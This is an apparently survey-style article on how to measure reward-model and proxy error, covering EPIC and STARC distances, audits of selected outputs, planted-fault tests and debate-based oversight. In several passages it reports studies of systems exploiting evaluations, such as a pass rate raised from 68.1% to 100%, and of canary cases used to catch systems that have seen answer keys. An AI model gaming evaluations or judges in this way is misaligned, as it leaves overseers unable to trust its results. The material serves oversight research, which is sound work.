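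The rule often stops too soon because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. If the fence ran 67° east of north, following it would take the walker almost due east, but the rule would still stop her because her proxy gain would fall to 0.8 per metre. In the tests, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, because its guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger.

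### Errors that help and errors that stall training

Some errors in a reward model do no harm, and a few are useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. This training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the push on an answer equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

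Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. These are the rewards in one of their simulations, and the starting probabilities below are invented. The last column shows what happens if the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well:

| Answer | Starting probability | Push with correct rewards | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
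| Best | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| All others together | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre answer is reinforced about 18 times as strongly as the best one because it is more common. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer has become even rarer, and training nearly stops. With the error, the model moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

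The same mechanism makes some modest overestimates harmful. If a common bad answer gets a mediocre score, training can stall on it even though the best answer scores higher. The 2ε argument does not cover this case because it assumes the optimiser finds the highest-scoring option.

Other errors make almost no difference. An answer that scores below the current average generally won't become more common, so exactly how low it scores usually doesn't matter, unless it is really the best answer. Errors about very rare answers also have little effect in a short training run. The one bad plan in a million that ruins a maximiser would barely affect such a run. In the proof, though, the probability below which an answer counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the result offers little reassurance about long runs.

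The theory covers only a single prompt and a much simplified language model, but it led Shang and colleagues to a practical experiment. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. In some runs it got half the reward for following one of them, and in others it got a reward only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work. Partial credit did better in some exceptions, so the result doesn't depend only on how easy each instruction is at the start.

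### How well accuracy predicts results

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, which is how often the model scores the better answer highest. Accuracy counts all the errors above equally. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with the results when people used the reward models. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

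Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. The scores were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which Malik and colleagues tested with 17 reward models. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced little improvement because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than reuse the model itself.

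Best-of-16 is mild optimisation that selects among ordinary answers like those in a benchmark, whereas reinforcement learning changes which answers the language model gives. These experiments probably also understate the difference, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run. A reward model that made the language model much worse after an early peak would still have looked good.

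Benchmark scores predict even less when people's tastes differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how benchmarks rank reward models with how well those models serve individual users' preferences. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, while two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. These correlations appear to come from rankings of only about six reward models, and if so, chance could easily have produced the differences.

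Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by not counting a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the language model's current average, since such answers are unlikely to become more common. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the truth. The new measure usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. Giving more weight to errors about common answers didn't consistently help.

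## How is the distance between two utility functions calculated?

Accuracy is a weak guide to a reward model's value partly because it counts harmless and ruinous mistakes equally. In simulations and benchmarks, where researchers know the true function, they can instead compare the whole learned function with the whole true one and express the difference as a single distance. But simply subtracting one function from the other gives a misleading answer.

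The buyer's three flats are truly worth 80, 60 and 30. A function that assigns them 160, 120 and 60 is wrong by up to 80 points, yet it leads to the same choice among the flats and among any lotteries over them. If the flats are instead worth 50.1, 50 and 49.9, and a proxy assigns them 49.9, 50 and 50.1, no value is wrong by more than 0.2, but the proxy reverses the order of every pair. The 2ε bound still holds, and a buyer who follows the proxy loses only 0.2 points, but that is the most she could have lost. A useful distance should not depend on the scale of the utilities, and should measure the possible loss relative to the amount at stake.

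### Changes that affect no decision

For an agent that acts over many steps, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the utility of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Two reward functions are equivalent for our purposes if they rank all policies in the same order. Three kinds of change preserve this order:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This works like a loan. The agent receives an advance on entering a state and repays it on leaving, and discounting makes the two cancel exactly. Over an endless run, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.
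- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for different results of the same action but keeps their average. If an action leads to two states equally often, we can add 5 points for one and subtract 5 for the other. We can also change the reward for an impossible step at will.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two reward functions rank policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. Converting each function to a standard form before measuring the distance can remove the effect of these changes.

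### EPIC

Researchers used to check a learned reward function mainly by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function, and that a good result may hide errors about options the policy didn't need. For example, a program that scores flats A, B and C at 80, 30 and 60 picks A, which is correct. But if somebody else buys A first, it picks C, the worst of the three.

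Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), requires no training. It has three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Convert each reward function to a form that shaping doesn't affect:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If shaping takes 10 points off every reward for leaving state s, it also lowers the average of R(s, A, S′) by 10, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ similarly cancels changes to the reward for entering s′, and the last term removes any constant.

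2. **Correlate.** Draw steps from a *coverage distribution* and calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical functions. Correlation ignores scale.

3. **Convert to a distance.** D = √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for functions that differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a correlation of zero gives 0.71.

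Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly optimises the learned function has a regret of at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards, and K limits how much more common any step can be under the two optimal policies than in the coverage distribution. The bound holds even in an untested environment, provided K still applies there, but it is very loose. If ‖R‖ is 1, K is 10 and γ is 0.99, the distance must be below about 0.00006 to guarantee a loss of at most one point. In practice, the distance is more useful for ranking reward functions than for predicting losses.

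It did that well in a simulated maze where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions from simulated data and added a fifth, called Mirage, that they designed to fool the method. They trained policies on each function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each function's distance from the true reward, measured on steps taken by a random policy, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two. True returns closer to zero are better.

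| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
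| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned functions, a small distance predicted a good policy in both mazes, whichever steps the researchers used to measure it. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely reached that spot and the expert had no reason to go there, so Mirage looked better than any learned function. Only the mixture of the two policies revealed the problem, because the expert moves got past the wall and the random moves then led away from the goal.

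The data can also cover too few transitions to calculate the canonical form properly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one square to another. An agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will see fewer than 400 of them, so the averages in EPIC's first step depend on unrecorded rewards. The paper adds further averages to the formula to make it less sensitive to these gaps.

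EPIC has another weakness, even with full coverage. It removes the effects of shaping and scaling but not of redistribution, so two reward functions that rank every policy identically can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes this weakness with a family of measures called Standardised Reward Comparison. The first step is again to canonicalise, but the standard form is now unaffected by redistribution as well as shaping. One way to compute this form is to choose any fixed policy, calculate the value V(s) of each state under that policy, and average R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the states S′ that the action can lead to. The next step is to *normalise* each function by dividing it by its size, and the last is to *measure* how far apart the results are. Skalse and Abate use half the ordinary straight-line distance,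 so their measure runs from 0 to 1.

A single choice among the three flats is simple enough to work by hand. A policy is then just a lottery over the flats, and canonicalising means subtracting the mean:

| Step | True utility U | Human estimate H |
|---|---|---|
| Values for A, B, C | 80, 60, 30 | 70, 75, 35 |
| Subtract the mean | 23.3, 3.3, −26.7 | 10, 15, −25 |
| Size (root of the summed squares) | 35.6 | 30.8 |
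| Divide by the size | 0.656, 0.094, −0.749 | 0.324, 0.487, −0.811 |

The straight-line distance between the two results is 0.52, so the STARC distance is 0.26.

To see what this number means, we need the worst-case regret as Skalse and colleagues define it. Take any two policies such that the proxy rates the second at least as high as the first. The worst-case regret is the most true utility that anyone can lose by switching from the first to the second. For the buyer's estimate, the worst switch is from flat A to a lottery with a 7/8 chance of B and a 1/8 chance of C. She values both at 70, but true utility falls from 80 to 56.25. The same calculation for other proxies gives:

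| Proxy | Values for A, B, C | Distance from U | Regret from picking the top flat | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility doubled | 160, 120, 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human estimate | 70, 75, 35 | 0.26 | 20 | 23.8 |
| Learned proxy | 66, 79, 30 | 0.33 | 20 | 28.0 |
| B and C swapped | 80, 30, 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 42 |
| True utility reversed | −80, −60, −30 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The main theorems in *STARC* show that the worst-case regret, divided by the gap in true utility between the best and worst policies, is between c₁ and c₂ times the distance, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants for the environment. The upper bound makes a small distance sufficient for a low worst-case regret, and the lower bound makes it necessary. The gap here is 50 points, and in the last four rows the worst-case regret divided by this gap is between 1 and 1.9 times the distance.

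EPIC has no such lower bound. Its upper bound is relative to the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the difference between the best and worst policies is tiny. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other measure with both bounds agrees with theirs up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve on it much. That is true of the guarantee, but their experiments show that constant factors can matter a lot in practice.

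One experiment compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments to see how well each distance measure correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC measure, rising to 0.873 with a different way of measuring size and distance. In a larger environment, a simulated robot arm, the distances had to be estimated from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the reversed reward, which should have been 2. The estimates still put the four functions compared with the true reward in the right order, but an error of 0.90 is too large to support a guarantee.

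### How far off can inferred values be?

Hong and colleagues proved their reassuring bound for the squared error in a reward function's parameters, a measure that has the same faults as plain subtraction. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the STARC distance instead and reaches much bleaker conclusions. It considers a machine that sees exactly how a person behaves and finds a reward function that explains this behaviour under its model of the person.

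If the machine assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. In a version of the paper's example, the buyer can move straight into a flat or rent for a year first, and her discount factor is 0.99. Suppose we add 99x points to her reward for renting and subtract 100x points from her reward for moving in a year later. The later loss is worth 99x to her today, so the changes cancel and she behaves the same way whatever x is. At a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss counts for only 98x, so renting first gains x points.

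Renting first matters more than anything else if x is a million, and avoiding it matters most if x is minus a million. At a discount factor of 0.98, these two reward functions are almost exact opposites, so the distance between them is nearly 1. But they produce the same behaviour in a person whose discount factor is 0.99, so the machine has to give the same answer for both. That answer must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

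Skalse and Abate describe two functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. By their formula, though, orthogonal functions are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. In the table of flats, a function at a distance of 0.5 would be a worse match than the learned proxy and slightly better than the function that swaps B and C.

A mistake about the results of actions has the same effect. Suppose someone on slippery ground steps right and is equally likely to go straight, drift up or drift down. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these results. Another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for either drift. Both average 1 point, so they produce the same behaviour on slippery ground. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

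Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. Two people with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random. Skalse and Abate concede that this case isn't very worrying by itself, since such people are unusual. But excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make a function large without making any decision matter more.

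If the error in the assumed amount of noise is the same for every choice, it does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. The program underestimated the buyer's dislike of damp because her choices about damp were noisier than her other choices.

Even with a correct model of the person, the difficulty remains if the machine uses the inferred rewards in a new environment. For example, we can't determine which of the walker's two reward functions to use on dry ground from observations on slippery ground, however many we have. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance in the new environment can be as large as 1.

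I don't think this shows that small modelling errors usually cause large mistakes, because the proofs allow any reward function, including one for a buyer with million-point loans hidden in her values. If no reward can be larger than 100 points, x is at most about 1, and using the wrong discount factor changes the estimated value of renting by about a point. Skalse and Abate recognise that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their results, as long as the true one is still allowed. Choosing that restriction again requires assumptions about what people want, which observing their behaviour more closely doesn't supply.

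### What the distance cannot settle

Worst-case regret can be too strict a test. The function that swaps B and C is 0.60 from true utility, further than the learned proxy, but a buyer who follows it gets the best flat, while one who follows the learned proxy loses 20 points. The large distance reflects a real risk if flat A might sell before she makes an offer, but if A is certain to stay available, the swap is harmless. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

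EPIC can understate the error because its result depends on how the coverage distribution weights the options. With equal weight on the three flats, the EPIC distance between the buyer's estimate and true utility is also 0.26. If flat B makes up only 1% of the distribution and the rest is split evenly between A and C, the distance falls to 0.05, even though she still buys B and loses 20 points.

Both methods also require evaluating the two functions being compared. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distances for datasets that contain the true rewards. With human values, the comparison needs a stand-in for the truth, and Gleave and colleagues suggest a reward function trained on a large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new function is within 0.10 of the stand-in,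 the new function is within 0.15 of the truth. But somebody has to establish the 0.05. If the people who supplied the data all overrate flats photographed through a wide-angle lens, a function with the same error will have a distance of zero from the stand-in.

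## How can the error be measured when true utility cannot be observed?

Distances such as EPIC and STARC require the true utility function, which nobody can supply for real people's values. The buyer can still learn something about how wrong her estimates are. She can rate the same flat twice, ask her friends, send a surveyor, include a flat with a known defect in her list, or move in and see what the flat is like in winter. Each method reveals some errors and misses others, so an error figure means little unless we know how it was measured.

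### Repeated and independent ratings

The easiest check is to collect several ratings of the same flats. If the buyer rates them again a month later without looking at her old scores, the differences show how much her judgement varies. If friends rate them independently, the differences also reflect what each friend knows, overlooks or likes.

Suppose two friends each score several hundred flats. Each friend's scores have a variance of 2, and the covariance between the two sets is 1.5. As before, a score is the true utility U, plus an error b that all raters share, plus one rater's independent noise n. Therefore:

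- variance of one friend's scores = Var(U + b) + Var(n) = 2
- covariance between the two friends = Var(U + b) = 1.5

Subtracting gives a noise variance of 0.5. Averaging ten such friends would cut it to 0.05.

We cannot tell from the ratings how the remaining 1.5 divides between true utility, U, and shared bias, b. If all of it is true utility, the average of many friends' ratings tracks U perfectly. If true utility contributes 0.5 and an unrelated shared bias contributes 1, the friends agree as much as before, but the average of their ratings has a correlation of only 0.58 with U. The calculation treats a shared bias as true utility. A bias that raises every score by the same amount does not affect the variances.

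AI judges have the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between two judges' errors, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes. These figures can't be calculated from the votes alone, because the calculation requires knowing which votes were wrong.

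### Comparison with a reference judgement

To detect shared bias, we need a more trusted assessment of at least some cases. The procedure is to draw cases at random, obtain the reference judgement for each, and subtract it from the estimate. A method called prediction-powered inference, which Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, build on, uses these differences to correct a much larger set of cheap scores:

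corrected average = average cheap score over all cases + average of (reference − cheap score) over the checked cases

Suppose the buyer's program gives 100,000 listings an average of 62 points. A surveyor visits 100 of them, picked at random, and scores them 7 points lower on average than the program. The corrected average is 55. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10, the correction has a standard error of 1 point. Scoring another million listings with the program wouldn't reduce the standard error, but 400 visits instead of 100 would halve it.

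Frankel and colleagues prove a similar limit for training. If a method fully removes the bias of cheap labels, its variance generally shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of trusted labels, however many cheap ones it uses. They therefore accept some bias in exchange for less noise. The best share of the correction to apply is roughly bias² / (bias² + standard error²). With a standard error of 1 point, this share is 98% if the program's bias is 7 points and 50% if it is 1 point.

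A reference judgement cannot reveal an error that it shares with the estimate being tested, and the same is true of a stand-in for a true reward function. The reference may also be less independent than it looks. Wahi describes a test of an AI judge of code quality in which people labelled only 15 of the 54 directories of code. A model calibrated to human labels supplied the labels for the other 39, so much of the measured agreement was between the AI judge and another model.

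### Why random audits are not enough

A random sample also gives little information about rare errors. A gross error here is an overestimate that would be disastrous to act on. If one case in 1,000 contains a gross error, a random sample of 3,000 cases has a 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, chance of containing none. Finding no gross errors in 3,000 cases therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

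If gross errors occur at a rate of 0.1%, a best-of-1,000 search will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and will select that candidate if the error gives it the highest score. Reducing that 63% to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. Establishing a rate that low takes an audit of about 300,000 random cases that finds no gross errors.

Auditing only what the search selects is much cheaper. The buyer can run the search 300 times on fresh candidates and send the surveyor only to the 300 winners, rather than to all 300,000 candidates the program scores. If none of the winners has a gross error, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of such searches select a candidate with one.

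Wahi makes the same point about AI judges. A judge can agree well with reference labels on ordinary examples and still make a kind of mistake too rare to affect the agreement figure. Optimisation can then fill the system's output with those mistakes. So auditors have to sample what the optimiser selects, and repeat the audit whenever the search widens or further training changes the system.

The optimiser must also not learn from the audit. Even a single summary score leaks information if engineers repeatedly use it to choose between versions or decide when to stop optimising. Wahi distinguishes between independent cases and an independent judge. New cases scored by the old judge can expose a system that memorised the old cases, but not one that exploits the judge. A new judge can expose that exploitation but may miss the memorisation if it scores only the old cases.

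### The signed proxy gap

An audit of selected outputs produces two averages, one of the proxy scores and one of the reference judgements. Wahi defines the *signed proxy gap* of a policy as its average proxy score minus its average true reward, with both measured on a common scale. In practice, the reference judgement stands in for true reward. Because overestimates and underestimates can cancel, a small gap doesn't prove that the proxy is accurate.

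Wahi also recommends reporting how much the gap has changed from its value before the policy was optimised. This separates the error that optimisation added from the error that was already there. A constant overestimate, which alters no choice, does not affect this figure.

An example with only five possible outputs, which Wahi calculates exactly, illustrates this. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The table follows from the probabilities and rewards in the example:

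| Proxy | Outputs | Average proxy score | Average true reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| A | Best of 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| B | Best of 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Both proxies end with a gap of 0.90. The gap rose from baseline by 0.91 for A and 0.46 for B, so optimisation created almost all of A's error and about half of B's. An audit of ordinary outputs would have detected the problem with B but not with A.

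The change does not measure harm, though. Proxy B has the smaller change but lowers true reward more. Proxy A raises true reward to about 0.68 with a smaller search, then lowers it as the search grows. Wahi therefore advises researchers to report the proxy score and the true reward separately, along with the gap.

A gap measured on ordinary outputs still applies approximately to a policy that stays close to the original. If the errors on individual outputs all lie within a range of width M, the gap can change by at most M × √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence from the original policy. For best-of-2, this limit is about 0.31M. For best-of-1,000, the formula gives a limit above M, but the gap can never change by more than M, so the formula adds no information about how far the gap may have moved from the earlier measurement.

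### Deliberate search for overrated cases

Auditors can also search deliberately for the proxy's worst mistakes. They look for outputs with high proxy scores, obtain reference judgements for them, and keep refining the ones the proxy overrates most. Wahi reports that a contract-analysis system had a clean pass rate of 68.1% on 47 test cases, and that exploiting the evaluation raised this to 100%.

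If a search finds a large error, the worst error must be at least that large, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because another method might have succeeded. In the five-output example, the worst possible gap for proxy A is 0.90. An optimiser with a penalty for leaving the original distribution ended with a gap of about 0.53 even at the weakest penalty Wahi tried, so examining only that optimiser would have underestimated the worst case.

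The chance of finding a flaw depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing a flaw, 100 attempts find it 1% of the time, 10,000 find it 63% of the time, and 30,000 find it 95% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. It concludes that the success of attacks on safety measures depends on the number of attempts allowed, the judge, the defences and what the attacker can access, so a success rate reported without these details is hard to interpret. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

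### Planted faults

Researchers can also plant known faults in a sound piece of work and count how many a judge finds. They need to know only that the damaged version is worse, not the true utility of either version.

Human experts do badly on this test. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a trial with reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found, on average, 2.6 to 3.0 of the errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, training reviewers helped little.

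AI reviewers find more errors, at least in recent tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the findings of all the systems raised the total to 93, so different models miss partly different errors.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the preregistration information and the statement that the authors had disclosed all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged the possibility that the authors had left out results. This is worrying for anyone who uses such systems to check a proxy, because much of the harm from using a proxy comes from what it omits.

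Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. The systems that caught the most errors also tended to make the most comments. One made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were correct.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoid this problem by also giving each system copies of the papers without planted errors. They planted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. The best system on the astrophysics papers was one the team had built. It caught 70.6% of the errors overall but only 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7% of the citation errors. A single detection rate therefore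 depends heavily on the mix of errors the experimenters plant.

Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers noticed only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real clinical trials, compared with about a third of the planted errors in the *BMJ* trial. The faults differed in kind, so the comparison is only weak evidence. A stronger reason for concern is that training on human approval may leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. If it does, the detection rate for planted faults overstates how many faults reviewers would catch in the work of a system trained this way.

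Litvak suggests correcting for missed faults by dividing the count of detected faults by the detection rate. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted faults of some type and find three natural ones, there are probably about 30 natural ones in total. The method fails for the omissions that no system caught, because it would require dividing by a detection rate of zero.

A planted case can also test whether a system is cheating. Wahi describes test cases called canaries, whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that reasons properly should fail such a case, so a pass suggests it has seen the answer key. But coincidence or a bug can also produce a pass, and a system that cheats only on some cases may not cheat on the canary.

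### Later outcomes

The simplest method is often to write down the estimate, wait, and compare it with what happens. For example, the buyer who moves into flat B will know by spring whether it is damp.

Even then, someone has to choose which outcome to measure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports two very different figures for published science. In a study published in 2018, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen *Science* papers and could reproduce the findings of only 26%. But journals retract at most a few papers per thousand. By the first measure, reviewers and editors approved mostly unreliable work, while by the second they almost never made a mistake. Neither figure is the share of papers that are wrong, because a correct result can't be reproduced if its authors have lost the data, and a false one can stand for decades without a retraction.

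People also see outcomes only for the options they choose. The buyer discovers that she overrated flat B and can measure her disappointment. But she never lives in flat A, so she never learns that she underrated it and can't measure her regret. This bias is partly convenient, because overestimates of chosen options do most of the harm. It also makes her too cautious about one kind of flat without showing her which flats she should have considered.

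The main weakness is delay. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has often corrected bad judgements this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake through a catastrophe.

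Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems that do research on projects that people finished after the AI's training cutoff. The testers already know how each project turned out, but the AI does not, so they can check its work without waiting for results. This works only for questions that research can settle, which may exclude the assessment of a system more capable than any before it.

### Can debate improve the reference judgement?

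Most of these methods are only as accurate as the judge they rely on. One proposal for improving the judge's accuracy is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Its proponents hope that each debater will expose the other's mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 non-experts across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a development in science or technology, such as supersonic passenger flight, then read an exchange and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

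In the main experiment, 92 people read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the control condition, called *consultancy*, 80 people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two statements, whether true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

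A final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than a coin toss, and a group that starts at 41% can improve by guessing again. The pattern of changes is more convincing, because the debate moved people mainly towards the right answer. Of the 54 people who had been wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, where people heard from a single adviser, they switched in both directions at about the same rate, with 16 of 39 moving to the right answer and 18 of 41 to the wrong one.

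Combining judges' votes improved accuracy further. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after a debate made them more confident but not more accurate.

Even so, a judge with this accuracy would make a poor reference. If a judge who is right 57.6% of the time checks a proxy that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree in 44% of cases, although the proxy is wrong in only 10%. The researchers also deliberately used unfamiliar factual questions, not long chains of reasoning, and wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them.

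The results for AI judges were mixed. When the judges were not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably help. The results may be mixed partly because the stronger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little to add.

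Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing only the proposer, in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

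Where it helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This improvement is useful because approving a wrong solution overestimates its utility. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present their conditions as a hypothesis.

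A different protocol lets the advisers change their minds. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two AI advisers who disagreed to find the exact point in dispute and try to settle it. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes that the advisers are broadly honest. It also relies on the judge accepting what they agree on, so the judge gets no warning if both settle on the same wrong answer.

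### Judgements that stay hard in pieces

When a task is too large for one person to judge, we can split it into smaller checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves how reliable this can be if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The reviewer checks randomly chosen parts of an argument, rejects it at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

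Suppose at least one in ten steps in any bad argument is wrong. A perfect reviewer needs 29 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad argument to 5%. A reviewer who misses one in five wrong steps needs 36. If this reviewer also wrongly objects to one in 100 sound steps, a completely sound argument passes all 36 checks only 70% of the time. With more checks, the reviewer accepts fewer bad arguments but also rejects more sound ones.

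The guarantee holds even if an AI tries to mislead the reviewer, but somebody has to establish the error rates for each kind of task. The guarantee also depends on faults being common enough to find. If a bad argument has only one wrong step in a thousand, the 36 checks find the wrong step about 3% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that some judgements stay hard however finely people divide the task. They consider using AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. One of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about whether the next system would secretly pursue its own goals. Experts disagree about such questions, and there are no known correct answers to check their judgements against. Dividing the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open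 question whether that is true of this kind of research.

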